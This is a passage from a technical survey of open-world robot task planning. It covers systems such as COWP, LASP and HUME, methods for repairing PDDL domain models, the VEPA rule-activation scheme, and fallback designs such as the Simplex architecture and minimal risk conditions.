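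Under this definition, the robot could "explain" the failed search by just withdrawing the assumption that the umbrella was in the kitchen, since without that assumption the search isn't expected to find anything. Hanheide and colleagues rule this out by requiring an explanation to give a definite value to every initially unknown variable that the actions' results depended on. The robot must therefore say where the umbrella might be, for example in a cupboard.

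Dora can then check the explanation by finding a person and asking. In the magazine example, it asks whether the room has a container, whether the magazine is in it, whether magazines are typically in containers and whether containers are typically in meeting rooms. It uses the first two answers to update its map of this building and the last two to update its general knowledge. Dora found explanations for most failed searches, but only one of two attempts to verify an explanation fully succeeded. In one run it did not look for an explanation because it mistook something else for the magazine and declared success.

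### COWP: asking a language model about each step

Dora's general knowledge came from a prepared graph of room and object types, so it could assume an umbrella only if someone had included umbrellas. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds*, used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, instead. Their system, COWP (Common sense-based Open-World Planning), deals with "situations", meaning unforeseen states that may prevent a plan from working as it normally would. Suppose a robot is about to serve water and the cup turns out to be dirty:

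1. The planner has already found a plan to take the cup, fill it at the tap and carry it to the table.
2. Before each action, the program asks GPT-3 whether the action is suitable in this situation, for example whether a robot should fill a cup with water if the cup is dirty.
3. If the answer is no, the program creates a predicate for "dirty", records that the cup is dirty, and adds a precondition that the "fill" action requires a cup that isn't.
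4. The planner tries again. If the robot can run a dishwasher, it may now plan to clean the cup.
5. If no plan remains, the program asks GPT-3 whether the robot could use other available objects, such as a bowl. If the answer is yes, it changes the model so that the robot can also fill a bowl. If several objects qualify, GPT-3 chooses the most suitable.
6. If no object qualifies, COWP reports "no solution".

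Ding and colleagues describe step 5 as adding an effect, although in their PDDL example it changes which objects the action applies to. In a demonstration, a real robot found a knife, a fork and a spoon in the cup it was supposed to deliver. It brought a bowl instead and explained why, whereas a person would probably have taken out the cutlery.

COWP can add conditions to an action and find new uses for it, but it can't give the robot a new physical skill, so it wouldn't help with Request C, watering the plant. None of the office robot's three actions involves pouring.

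For the 2022 test, crowd workers described 561 valid situations that could disrupt one of six dining tasks, such as setting a table. COWP and three other methods attempted each task in simulation, with 150 trials per task and one situation per trial. Six volunteers judged whether the resulting plans were acceptable. COWP had the highest success rate on all six tasks.

The journal version, *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports a separate, larger test with 1,085 situations, 12 tasks and five other methods:

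| Method | Tasks completed | Situations handled |
|---|---|---|
| COWP | 67.8% | 36.9% |
| ProgPrompt (language model writes plans as program code) | 61.8% | 30.1% |
| Planner with a fixed external knowledge base | 55.1% | 17.3% |
| Inner Monologue (language model replans from feedback) | 54.0% | 22.1% |
| Closed-world planner | 44.3% | 0.0% |
| Language model without an action model | 10.2% | 0.0% |

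The first column overstates how well the methods cope with the unexpected. Each action had a 10% chance of meeting a situation, so an eight-step plan had a 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% chance of meeting none. That is probably why the closed-world planner completed 44.3% of tasks without handling a single situation. The second column is more informative, and it shows that COWP handled just over a third of situations.

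Many of the other situations were beyond the robot's abilities, such as a power cut, a dry tap or a locked kitchen door. A better language model wouldn't change that, but it should give better answers about cups and bowls. The version of GPT-3 in this test is long out of date, and the choice of model mattered. With the weakest version tested, COWP would go on to serve water in a dirty cup, and it handled 6% of situations in the glass-washing task, compared with 18% with the best version.

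### LASP: learning from an error

COWP needs a person or a perception system to describe the situation before the robot acts. *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes LASP, a system that identifies what the domain model lacked after an action goes wrong.

In their main example, a robot has to heat milk. The bottle isn't safe for the microwave, so the milk has to go into something else, but the model doesn't say that the something else must be able to hold liquid. The planner chooses a sandwich. The robot pours the milk over it, and LASP receives a description of the result: the milk has soaked the sandwich and run onto the table. It then proceeds as follows:

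1. A language model, GPT-4, lists possible causes of the error.
2. For one of these causes, it states a precondition that would have prevented the error: the target of pouring must be a container.
3. It judges whether the existing predicates can express this. If they can't, LASP adds a new one, is-container.
4. LASP gives the new predicate a value for every known object. To do so, it looks for the property in the environment whose name is closest in meaning, here "can contain liquid", and copies its values.
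5. The planner tries again. If it finds no plan because no listed object qualifies, GPT-4 chooses one from the surroundings, such as a cup, and LASP adds it.
6. The robot carries out the new plan. If the same error recurs, LASP tries the next possible cause. If a different error occurs, it starts again with that one.

Chen and colleagues tested LASP on nine incomplete models for four kitchen tasks, with five runs for each. It succeeded in every run on seven of the models. It succeeded in 80% of runs on the model that didn't require a container for the milk, and in 60% on a model that also lacked a rule about hot objects. Inner Monologue heated the milk in 20% of runs, and two other methods that relied on a language model for planning never did.

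The milk failures all came from step 3. GPT-4 worked out that the target had to be a container, but wrongly judged that the existing predicates could express this. A translator makes a similar mistake when it picks the nearest predicate for a request. GPT-4's mistake affects an action's definition, so it could distort later plans as well as the current one.

In the tests, LASP also had advantages that an office robot wouldn't have. A complete hidden model determined whether each action succeeded, and the environment supplied the true values of properties on request. LASP assumes that the model already lists every effect of each action. It also learns only after an error, such as spilling the milk. That may be acceptable in a kitchen, but not if the first error could injure a person or destroy something valuable.

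### HUME: checking guesses before relying on them

*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines Dora's separation of guesses from knowledge with a language model's broader general knowledge. In its system, HUME, the language model may propose that an object exists, that it has some attribute or that an action has some effect. The model marks each of these hypotheses as true, false or unknown, and most come with a condition under which the robot can check them.

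For the request "deliver a zero-sugar drink to the table", one hypothesis might be that the fridge contains a drink, which the robot can check by opening it and looking inside. A second hypothesis, that the drink is zero-sugar, depends on the first, and the robot can check it only while holding the can. The program adds a checking action to the plan for each hypothesis. Handling an object with an unconfirmed hypothesis has an action cost of 10 instead of 1, so the planner tends to schedule the checks early.

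The planner always assumes that a check will succeed. If the check fails, the language model proposes something else, taking into account what the robot has already ruled out. In a real home, the robot took a can from the fridge, turned it in front of its camera, and found that it was the ordinary version. It then looked on the kitchen island, put the first can down, and found the right one. In another demonstration, a robot guessed that a microwave's increase button added ten seconds. It pressed the button, saw that the time rose by only five, and corrected the button's effect in its model.

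Xiao and colleagues compared three ways of dealing with missing knowledge: leaving the domain model unchanged, adding the language model's guesses as facts, and adding them as hypotheses to check. They tested each with a classical planner and with GPT-4.1 as planner. Their simulations included eight household tasks in five houses with an average of 52 objects each, and a real robot attempted five tasks three times each. Planners with the unchanged model consistently failed in the simulated block world. With both kinds of planner, adding guesses as facts helped a great deal, and checking them helped further. For example, a robot asked to put away a remote control with a red button might put away the first remote it found if it took the guesses as facts.

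HUME can even start on Request C. It takes missing predicates from the request itself, so it could write the goal as (watered plant) and ask the language model which action might achieve it. But its set of actions is fixed, so for the office robot it might suggest that putting the plant down in the kitchen waters it. If the robot then looked at the soil and correctly judged that the plant hadn't been watered, it would reject the suggestion, and HUME would propose another. Xiao and colleagues don't let the language model declare a task impossible, because it might give up too early, so the robot would stop only when it reached the limit on attempts. An agent whose actions clearly can't water the plant would do better to refuse at the start, but a robot that could operate a tap might discover how to do the task.

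### When a guess becomes an axiom

GPT-3 suggested that a person could drink water from a pan. Ding and colleagues counted such plans as failures, since drinking from a pan is possible but not what people do. The suggestion would only be odd in a conversation, but in a planning model it becomes a rule with the same status as "the robot can't enter a locked room". A plan that serves water in a pan is then valid and will pass a step-by-step check. The rule will also apply to the next person's request unless the program removes it.

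A wrong precondition has the opposite result. Suppose a language model outputs advice against carrying boxes into an office where people are working, and the program adds this as a precondition. If someone is always in the office, Request D, the delivery of box1, becomes unsolvable. The agent could produce a correct certificate that no plan exists, but the proof would rest on that advice. The agent would then tell the person that the delivery was impossible, when it might only have been slightly disruptive.

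The opinion can also depend on the wording of the question. COWP's questions use the word "suitable", and performance fell when Ding and colleagues replaced it with "possible" or "recommended". Newer language models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a plan depends on the particular objects in the building, and common sense covers only what is usually true. For example, a bowl is usually suitable for water, but the one in the building may be cracked or used by a dog.

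The four systems check their additions in different ways:

| System | What it adds | What checks the addition | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Assumed rooms and objects | A search with the robot's own sensors | The robot mistakes another object for the one it wants |
| COWP | Preconditions and new uses for objects | Only the language model's answer | A wrong answer stays in the model |
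| LASP | Preconditions, predicates and objects | Whether the error recurs | A rule that is too strict also prevents the error |
| HUME | Objects, attributes and effects | A camera image, usually judged by a vision-language model | The image is misleading, or the hypothesis has no check |

HUME's check failed when the robot mistook a fish burger for a chicken burger, because the robot's grip can hide the front of the packaging. HUME also accepts a hypothesis unchecked if the language model gives no condition for checking it. The language model can therefore still add an unchecked fact to the domain model, although less often than in COWP.

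A valid plan's guarantee now also depends on the additions it uses, so a formally constrained agent should be able to identify them. Dora's predicates already make this possible because they distinguish assumed locations from known ones. A program could similarly label each of a language model's answers with its source and use it only for the current task until the robot or a person has confirmed it.

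An agent should check an addition more carefully when a mistake would do more harm, just as it should when a person says a door is open. A robot that is wrong about whether a container can hold milk would discover the mistake only after pouring, so it should check the container first.

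## Repairing the model and checking the repair

A changed action definition stays in the model, and every later plan may rely on it, whereas an umbrella that the robot assumes for one errand can be removed afterwards. Changing action definitions to meet given constraints is the main form of model repair. Bercher and colleagues distinguish repair from model acquisition, which builds a model from little or nothing and usually needs many recorded plans. Repair starts from a model that typically already solves some tasks, so a single example of what is wrong may be enough.

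The smallest possible change is an atomic repair, which adds or removes one precondition or one effect of one action. For example, an atomic repair could delete the precondition "the destination is not locked" from the office robot's move action. Unlike an excuse, which changes only the initial state, an atomic repair changes only an action. Atomic repairs use only the predicates and actions that the model already has, so no number of them can make Request C, watering the plant, expressible.

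Researchers have studied four main kinds of constraint:

| Constraint on the repaired model | Office example | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| A task must be solvable | Some plan gets box1 into the archive | PSPACE-complete |
| A plan known to work must be valid | Picking up box1, moving to the office and putting it down delivers it | NP-complete |
| A plan known to fail must be invalid | The robot can't put down a box it never picked up | NP-complete |
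| Plans must follow a pattern over time | The robot never picks up a second item before putting down the first | NP-complete to PSPACE-complete |

The last column is about deciding whether a limited number of edits is enough. Given a plan, a program can check any proposed repair quickly by running the plan through the changed model. Finding the right edits may still take very long in the worst case, as is typical of NP-complete problems. Without a plan, even checking a repair means solving a planning task, which is PSPACE-complete. These results are for models written out fact by fact. For models with variables, the problem is at least as hard, and its exact complexity is unknown.

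### Finding the smallest repair

*Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) uses plans as test cases for a domain model. A modeller supplies a plan that should work, and the program looks for the smallest set of edits to the domain model that makes the plan valid.

Suppose the office robot can also scan the label of an item it is holding, but the modeller forgot to write that pick-up makes "holding" true. A colleague knows that the robot can pick up box1, scan it, move to the office and put it down. The program finds the mistake as follows:

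1. It runs the plan with no edits. The plan stops at scan, because in the model the robot isn't holding box1. Two edits could fix this: deleting "holding" from scan's preconditions or adding it to pick-up's effects. Any successful repair must include at least one of them, so the program records the pair as a conflict.
2. It chooses a smallest set of edits that includes something from every conflict so far. Suppose it deletes scan's precondition. The plan now stops at put-down, which also requires "holding". The new conflict has three members: deleting that precondition, adding "holding" to pick-up's effects, or adding it to scan's effects.
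3. Adding "holding" to pick-up's effects belongs to both conflicts, so this single edit is now the smallest choice. The whole plan works, and the program returns the edit.

A hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection. Each candidate repair is a smallest hitting set for the conflicts found so far, so the first one that works is also a smallest repair. Size matters because a plan can always be repaired trivially by deleting all its preconditions and adding the goal to the last action's effects.

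Preconditions that require a fact to be false complicate the method, because an edit that enables one action can block another. The program then records conditional conflicts, which require any repair that includes certain edits to also include at least one of certain others.

Lin and colleagues tested the program on 38 planning domains, after introducing one random error into each of up to half of each domain's actions. Each error was an extra precondition, an extra effect or a missing effect. The program repaired all but one of 5,460 cases within half a second, so the worst-case complexity seems to matter little in practice. About 73% of the repairs reversed an error they had introduced. Lin and colleagues don't treat this figure as a measure of quality, because a modeller doesn't know what the real mistake is and can only judge which repair looks preferable.

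### Plans that should fail

Without the scan, the same example has two smallest repairs. Adding "holding" to pick-up's effects makes the plan valid, but so does deleting it from put-down's preconditions. The second repair would let the robot put down boxes it had never picked up.

*Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to negative plans, which the repaired model must reject. In the office example, one negative plan is to move to the office and put down box2 while the box is still in the kitchen. Requiring this plan to fail at its second step leaves only the correct repair. The program requires as input the step at which each negative plan fails. A robot can often supply this information, for instance when its motion-planning software finds no way to grasp an object. Finding a smallest repair is NP-complete even if all the supplied plans are negative.

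### Repair by language models

Like a planner, this repair program does not use the meanings of names. If two repairs are equally small, it returns either one, although a person could tell which is right from the words "pick-up" and "holding", and a language model can use the same clues.

*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tested 14 open-weight language models and GPT-4o on 12 of the damaged domains from the 2025 work. One prompt contained only the damaged domain and asked for edits that fitted the apparent purpose of each action. The other also contained plans that should work and plans that should fail. The table gives the scores of the repair program and the best language models. F1 combines the share of proposed edits that were correct with the share of correct edits that were proposed, and 1 is a perfect score.

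| Method | F1 | Test plans that behaved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Repair program | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, domain only, high reasoning effort | 0.87 | 82% |
| GLM 5.2, with test plans, high reasoning effort | 0.82 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with test plans, high reasoning effort | 0.82 | 92% |

The language models were much better at finding the original errors, but they didn't reliably meet the constraints. In the Thoughtful domain, only 6% of the test plans behaved correctly after GLM 5.2 made repairs without test plans, and the result was the same for DeepSeek V4 Pro with them. One wrong edit to a common action can spoil almost every plan, so a nearly correct list of edits may be little use.

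With default reasoning and no test plans, the best model from 2025 had an F1 of 0.53 and the best from 2026 had 0.85. The strongest closed models of late 2026 were not in the study and may do better. However, the domains are public, so the models may have seen the correct versions in training. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend having a language model rank the plausible repairs and a symbolic program ensure that the chosen one passes every test, but they haven't yet built such a system.

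### Constraints on every plan

A list of plans can't express a rule such as "the robot carries one item at a time", because infinitely many plans could break it. The office model has no such rule, so the robot may hold both boxes at once. Sheng and Bercher (2026), in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, state rules of this kind in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. Their example is

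G(pick → X(¬pick U drop))

Here G means "always", X means "from the next step" and U means "until". After every pick, the robot may not pick again until it drops something. The formula also requires the drop to happen, so it rules out plans that end with the robot still holding an item.

A constraint can use such a pattern in four ways:

- **Positive:** every action sequence that fits the pattern must be a valid plan.
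- **Negative:** no sequence that fits the pattern may be a valid plan.
- **Existential:** at least one valid plan must fit the pattern.
- **Universal:** every valid plan must fit the pattern.

If the pattern is a list of plans, the first three kinds are NP-complete. Universal constraints, the fourth kind, are PSPACE-complete even for a list, because the program must check that no plan the model allows is an exception. If the pattern can describe sequences of any length, all four kinds are PSPACE-complete. An office would need universal constraints for safety rules, because a rule against entering a room has to hold for plans that nobody has thought of yet.

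### Two bad repairs for Request A

Request A, to take box1 into the locked archive, has no plan, so a program could treat it as a repair problem. Either of two edits would make it solvable. One deletes the precondition that the destination is not locked, so the robot can move into the archive. The other deletes the precondition that the robot must be in a room to put something down there, so the robot can pick up box1 in the mailroom and put it down in the archive without going there. Since each repair takes one edit, a program can't choose between them by counting edits. If a person supplies the plan "pick up box1, move to the archive, put it down", only the first edit makes that plan work.

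Neither edit is right. After the first, the planner returns a valid plan, but the robot drives into a locked door. The edit also applies to every room, so the robot may later try to cut through a different locked room.

If the robot can physically turn a key, the correct repair is a new unlock action. The action might require the robot to hold the right key and be next to the door, and it would leave the room unlocked. No atomic repair can create this action, so a modeller would have to write it. If the robot can't turn a key, the model is already correct.

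In that case, the building should change. Bercher and colleagues describe environment design, in which someone changes the world in ways that the agent can't, such as a warehouse supervisor moving shelves to clear a robot's path. Each change to the model must then match a change that somebody can make in the world. For Request A, a colleague unlocks the archive, the robot records that it is open, and the action definitions stay the same.

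### Descriptions and prohibitions

The precondition "not locked" may mean that the robot physically can't get through a locked door, or that the archive is off limits even if the door would open with a push. Both meanings look the same in PDDL, but deleting the precondition has different consequences. In the first case the new plan fails, and in the second it works but the robot breaks a rule.

The second result is harder to notice, and the usual evidence is misleading because an action can succeed without being allowed. Someone who watches the robot enter the archive without difficulty now has "a plan known to work", and a repair program that takes this plan as a test case will delete the prohibition.

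Different people should therefore be able to change each kind of precondition. Anyone with good evidence from a sensor, a test or a colleague who has just tried the door can correct a description, though they may still be wrong. Bercher and colleagues discuss RADAR, a decision-support system that lets users override parts of the planner's model. Because the planner sometimes has better information than the user, the two may have to settle a disputed part through dialogue. A prohibition depends on authority, so a correct report that the door is open doesn't lift it, and only the person responsible for the archive, or someone they have authorised, should be able to do so.

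A modeller can make this practical by keeping prohibitions out of the action definitions and writing them as universal constraints that the repair program can't edit. For instance, one constraint could forbid any plan that moves the robot into the archive. The program could then not solve Request A by letting the robot through the door. But it could still make the other edit, which lets the robot put box1 down in the archive from the mailroom without entering. A negative plan would block that edit too. Constraints only exclude the bad repairs that someone has anticipated, so a person should still read the proposed edit before it takes effect.

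### Tests for a proposed repair

A repair with few edits preserves most of what the modeller wrote, and a person can review it quickly. But the correct repair isn't always the smallest. For Request A, the correct repair adds an unlock action, which needs at least one effect and several preconditions, while each bad repair needs only one deletion.

**Plausibility.** A language model can judge whether an edit makes sense, and would probably object to a robot that puts boxes down in rooms it isn't in. Its approval is weaker evidence. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues repaired descriptions of objects, initial states and goals, not action definitions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote each description, and the same model acted as a critic that compared it with the original text. The critic's verdicts carried very little information. When the researchers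 checked 24 descriptions by hand, 9 of the 12 that the critic had accepted were faithful to the text, but so were 8 of the 12 it had rejected.

In one group of domains, repeated repair also lowered the share of descriptions that matched a reference version from 67% to 57%. A mismatch isn't always an error, but the repairs didn't bring the descriptions closer to the reference. GPT-4.1 mini is an old, small model, but Rosa and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Again, many descriptions passed the automatic checks, while matches with the reference varied more.

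**Regression tests.** After a repair, a program can rerun every plan that used to work. This takes little computation and catches edits that add a precondition or remove an effect that other plans need. However, deleting a precondition can never invalidate an existing plan. Both bad repairs for Request A would pass any test set containing only plans that should work. The test set also needs plans that should fail, such as driving into a locked room.

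**Comparing solution sets.** Ideally, a program would compare all the valid plans before and after the repair and show what had changed. The valid plans of a classical task form a regular language, and checking whether one regular language contains another is PSPACE-complete in general. Bercher and colleagues suggest requiring that a repair never remove valid plans. That protects existing abilities, but both bad repairs for Request A meet this requirement, because they add many new plans and remove none. For safety, the new plans need more attention than the old ones.

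**Trying the plans.** Bercher and colleagues also describe a 2023 method by Sreedharan and Katz, which starts from a model that allows too much. A planner generates several different plans, a simulator tests them, and each failure leads to a stricter model. An office could use a simulator to catch the collision with the locked door, but the simulator wouldn't flag a robot entering a forbidden room unless someone had programmed that rule into it.

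### Rules that must earn their effect

VEPA, a system published in October 2026, combines several of these tests. It maintains rules about what a language-model agent may do, such as whether it may send a particular file to a particular person. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, separate three jobs that a simpler system might leave to one language model:

1. **Proposal.** A language model sees cases that the current rules got wrong and suggests changes. It can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
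2. **Verification.** A program rejects any set of rules that is badly formed or contains a conflict, meaning two rules that give opposite answers for some possible case. For example, "refuse to send confidential files outside the company" conflicts with "allow any file to go to an auditor" if an auditor can be an outsider.
3. **Activation.** A verified rule takes effect only after enough cases have supported it, and it loses its effect if later cases contradict it.

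The program also counts regressions, which are cases that the old rules decided correctly but the new ones don't. Unlike conflicts, regressions don't automatically rule out a change. VEPA scores each set of rules on regressions and on errors repaired, then picks the set whose lower score is highest.

For activation, VEPA estimates a cautious upper limit on each rule's error rate. If s past cases support the rule and c contradict it, the limit is

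U = the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(α₀ + c, β₀ + s)

where Beta is a probability distribution over possible error rates, α₀ and β₀ describe the starting assumption, and δ is the accepted chance that the true rate is higher. The rule takes effect if U is below a set threshold. Suppose all error rates are equally likely at the start (α₀ = β₀ = 1), δ is 5% and the threshold is 10%. A rule with no contradictions then needs 28 supporting cases, and a single contradiction raises the requirement to 44. If the language model rewrites the rule, the program recounts all past cases under the new wording.

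In tests on three safety and security benchmarks, the active rules eventually covered 80% to 89% of new cases. On the cases they covered, they were more accurate than a language model without memory and than two systems that store their lessons as text. The final F1 was 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.76 on another, beating the best alternative by 0.02 and 0.09. In a test that mixed all three benchmarks, removing the verifier lowered F1 by 0.13 and removing the activation step lowered it by 0.03.

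Verified rules can still be wrong, as these scores show. Verification ensures that the rules don't contradict each other and that the same case always gets the same answer. These guarantees apply only after a language model has translated the agent's action into a fixed set of fields, such as recipient and type of data, and that translation can contain errors. VEPA also can't learn a rule about something that no field describes.

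An office robot could use the same separation of jobs for its domain model. A language model would propose an edit, a program would run the positive and negative plans, and the edit would stay inactive until there was enough evidence for it. This process suits descriptions, such as whether a new trolley fits through a door. For prohibitions, the responsible person should decide whether to activate the edit, because twenty-eight uneventful trips into the archive don't give the robot permission to enter.

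### Planning before the repair is ready

Sometimes the modeller can list the possible repairs, but nobody yet knows which is right. *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) lets each action have possible preconditions and effects as well as known ones. A completion of the model specifies which of the possible ones are real, so n of them give 2ⁿ completions. The paper's planner, DeFault, looks for a plan that fails in as few completions as possible.

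Suppose the office is upstairs and the robot can take box1 there by lift or by ramp. The modeller is unsure about three things: whether the lift requires a pass, which the robot doesn't have; whether the ramp drains the battery; and whether put-down requires a charged battery. There are eight completions:

| Plan | Fails if | Completions in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | The lift requires a pass | 4 of 8 |
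| Ramp | The ramp drains the battery and put-down requires a charged one | 2 of 8 |

DeFault would prefer the ramp. A planner that ignored the open questions might take the lift because it was quicker.

Counting completions exactly is slow when there are many open questions. DeFault can instead count the smallest combinations that would make a plan fail, treating a single possible cause as worse than a combination of two. The lift has a single cause and the ramp has one pair, so the ramp still ranks higher. In Weber and Bryce's tests, this approximation solved more problems than exact counting and often found better plans. However, DeFault solved fewer problems when it considered the open questions (at most 1,081) than when it ignored them (1,751). In a direct comparison, the simplest version that considered them found the more robust plan 629 times and the less robust one 155 times.

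Their agent, Goalie, carries out DeFault's plans and learns from the results. If an action changes the state, Goalie concludes that the action succeeded, so any possible precondition that was false at the time isn't a real one. If nothing changes, one of those preconditions may have blocked the action. Goalie replans once it can tell that the current plan has failed or that the next action will fail. With cautious plans, it generally took fewer actions on long tasks and replanned less often, although planning sometimes took up to ten times as long.

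The count treats all completions as equally likely and covers only the doubts someone has listed. If that list is complete, a plan that works in every completion is as well verified as any other plan. A plan that works in only six of eight completions is less well verified, and a formally constrained agent needs permission to use it.

Goalie also learns by trying actions that might fail, which is reasonable for a lift but not for a rule. If a modeller listed "the archive is not off limits" as a possible precondition of move, Goalie could enter the archive without being stopped and conclude that the rule didn't exist. Doubts about prohibitions should therefore go to the person responsible for the rule, and the robot should not be allowed to test them.

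## Falling back when no verified plan is available

Repairs take time, and so do answers from whoever is responsible for a rule. Until they arrive, the robot has no verified plan for the request, and it may already be holding a box. Its fallback is what it does in the meantime. The four main kinds keep different parts of the usual guarantee:

| Fallback | Office example | What the agent can still guarantee |
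|---|---|---|
| Stop in a safe state | Put box1 down and wait in the mailroom | Safety, if the model is right about which states are safe |
| Do the part it can verify | Deliver box1 and leave the plant | The goals the plan reaches, on the usual conditions |
| Hand over to a person | Ask a colleague to carry the box | Only its own conduct until the person takes over |
| Let a less constrained planner act | A language model chooses the next move | Only what a separate check enforces at each step |

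A formally constrained agent may let a less constrained planner act only if its rulebook provides for this.

### Doing part of the request

An ordinary planning goal is all or nothing. In oversubscription planning, each goal g has a value u(g), and the planner looks for the plan π that maximises

U(π) = Σ u(g), summed over the goals that hold when π ends

while keeping the plan's cost within a budget. Suppose someone asks the office robot to bring both boxes to the office and water the plant, and the battery will last for five actions. Delivering box1 takes three actions, delivering box2 takes four and delivering both takes six. If box1 is worth 5 and box2 is worth 3, the robot delivers box1. With charge for one more action, it would deliver both.

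The guarantee for the delivered box is just as strong. But the planner never reports failure, because the empty plan is always within budget. The agent therefore has to compare the result with the request and tell the person what was left out. The model can't express watering as a goal, so the agent must set it aside before planning and report it separately.

Adding up values also assumes that each part is worth having alone. A customer who asks an airline to cancel a booking and refund the fare may be worse off with only the cancellation. A modeller can avoid this by giving a value to the pair and none to the cancellation alone, but only if someone has noticed that the two belong together.

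### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping can create a hazard, for example when a robot blocks a fire exit, even though it seems the most cautious choice. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) studies robots that plan faster by using a reduced model, which leaves out some possible outcomes of each action. If an omitted outcome occurs, the robot has no planned action and must pause where it is to make a new plan.

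In one example, a robot traveling along a sidewalk slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. If the reduced model ignores sliding, the robot may have to replan in traffic. A car that replans in the middle of an intersection after missing a turn has the same problem. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore propose that an agent replan only in states that the user has approved for replanning.

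Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability in the full model that action a leads from state s to s′. Let θ′(s, a) be the outcomes that the reduced model M′ keeps, and let D(s′) be true if pausing in s′ is risky. The states to avoid are

NSE(M′) = {s′ | T(s, a, s′) > 0, D(s′) is true, and s′ ∉ θ′(s, a)}

These states can occur, are dangerous to pause in, and are missing from the reduced model's predictions. The method adds detail in the states that lead to the street, because detail added at the street itself comes too late for the planner to choose a lower speed or prepare an action for a slide. It uses random sample walks to estimate the chance of reaching a risky state, then applies the full model where that chance is high and considers only the most likely outcome elsewhere.

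In tests on vehicle charging, a racetrack and sailing, this greatly reduced replanning in risky states without increasing run time. The tests used the full model where the estimated chance was at least 0.25. A single fast step on the sidewalk would fall below that threshold, but three in a row would exceed it (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). A designer would probably want a much lower threshold for a robot near traffic.

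The method needs a full model, which the office robot lacks. The idea of approved states still applies, since a modeller can mark the rooms where the robot may wait. The robot must also be able to reach one of these rooms from wherever its plan fails.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a formal version of that condition in the Simplex architecture, which dates from about the late 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It combines a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simpler verified controller, and a verified decision module that chooses between them. In an example from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the verified controller keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground by performing a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

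The decision module has to switch to the verified controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. The recoverable states are a subset of these, and from any of them the verified controller can keep the system within that subset indefinitely. A common rule is to shrink the recoverable set by the distance the system could travel before the next check, and to switch when the system leaves the smaller set.

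For example, a robot that moves toward a wall at 1 m/s and brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 1 m to stop. If the decision module checks every 0.2 seconds, the robot may cover another 0.2 m before the next check. The module should therefore take over when the wall is 1.2 m away, although the robot is still safe at that point.

Switching back also needs a rule. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the verified controller in control for a minimum time so that the system settles first. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the decision module and the verified controller run in every control cycle, which an operating system crash can prevent.

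Writing a verified backup controller in advance is often difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that verification. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), systems of this kind check proposed command sequences as they run and fall back to a stored safe sequence if the check runs out of time.

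A planning agent, such as a robot, can copy this arrangement. A language model proposes an action from the domain model, and a checker computes the next state and looks for a verified plan from there to an approved waiting place. If the checker finds one, the robot stores that plan and takes the action. If the checker finds none or takes too long, the robot follows the last plan it stored.

Only the safety guarantee carries over, so the robot may retreat every time and never complete the request. Simplex lets an unverified program choose among known actions, but gives no guarantee for actions outside the model. An unverified flight controller may choose its commands in any way, but they are ordinary commands to the engine and control surfaces, so the decision module can predict what they do. The office model, however, can't predict what happens when the robot tips a watering can.

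### The minimal risk condition

Automated driving has a fallback for when a vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. SAE International, an engineering association, calls these conditions the operational design domain in its standard J3016. It calls the fallback state the minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue.

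The level of automation determines who brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. At Level 3, the system prompts a person to take over, and that person must be ready to do so. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach the condition without help. Depending on the circumstances, the vehicle might stop in its lane, pull off the road or drive back to a depot.

Designers choose the fallback before the vehicle sets off, and at Level 4 it works even if nobody responds. An office robot that hands a task to a person likewise needs a fallback planned in advance for when no one comes, such as putting the box down in an approved room. Whoever takes over also needs to know the state of the task, including where the box is.

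The car's way of detecting the boundary is harder for the office robot to copy. A car may recognise snow without being able to drive in it, but the robot has only one vocabulary for both noticing trouble and acting. A modeller could add predicates that serve only as warnings, such as "the floor is wet", and require the robot to retreat when one becomes true, but these would cover only the kinds of trouble someone had thought of.

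The rulebook can also define a handover as an action. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) analyses the airline customer-service policy in τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. If a passenger has already flown part of a booking, the agent must refuse to cancel it and must transfer the customer to a person. It does so by calling a transfer tool and then sending a fixed message, and a program can check both steps.

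### Actions that no rule covers

Customer-service agents of this kind usually don't have the sort of domain model a planner uses. A language model calls tools, such as programs that look up a booking or issue a refund, and a monitor checks each call against a formal rulebook. If no rule covers a call, a default-deny monitor blocks it and a default-allow monitor lets it through.

The office model uses default deny for actions and default allow for circumstances. The robot can't take an action that the model doesn't define, but it may take a defined action in any circumstances that the preconditions don't exclude.

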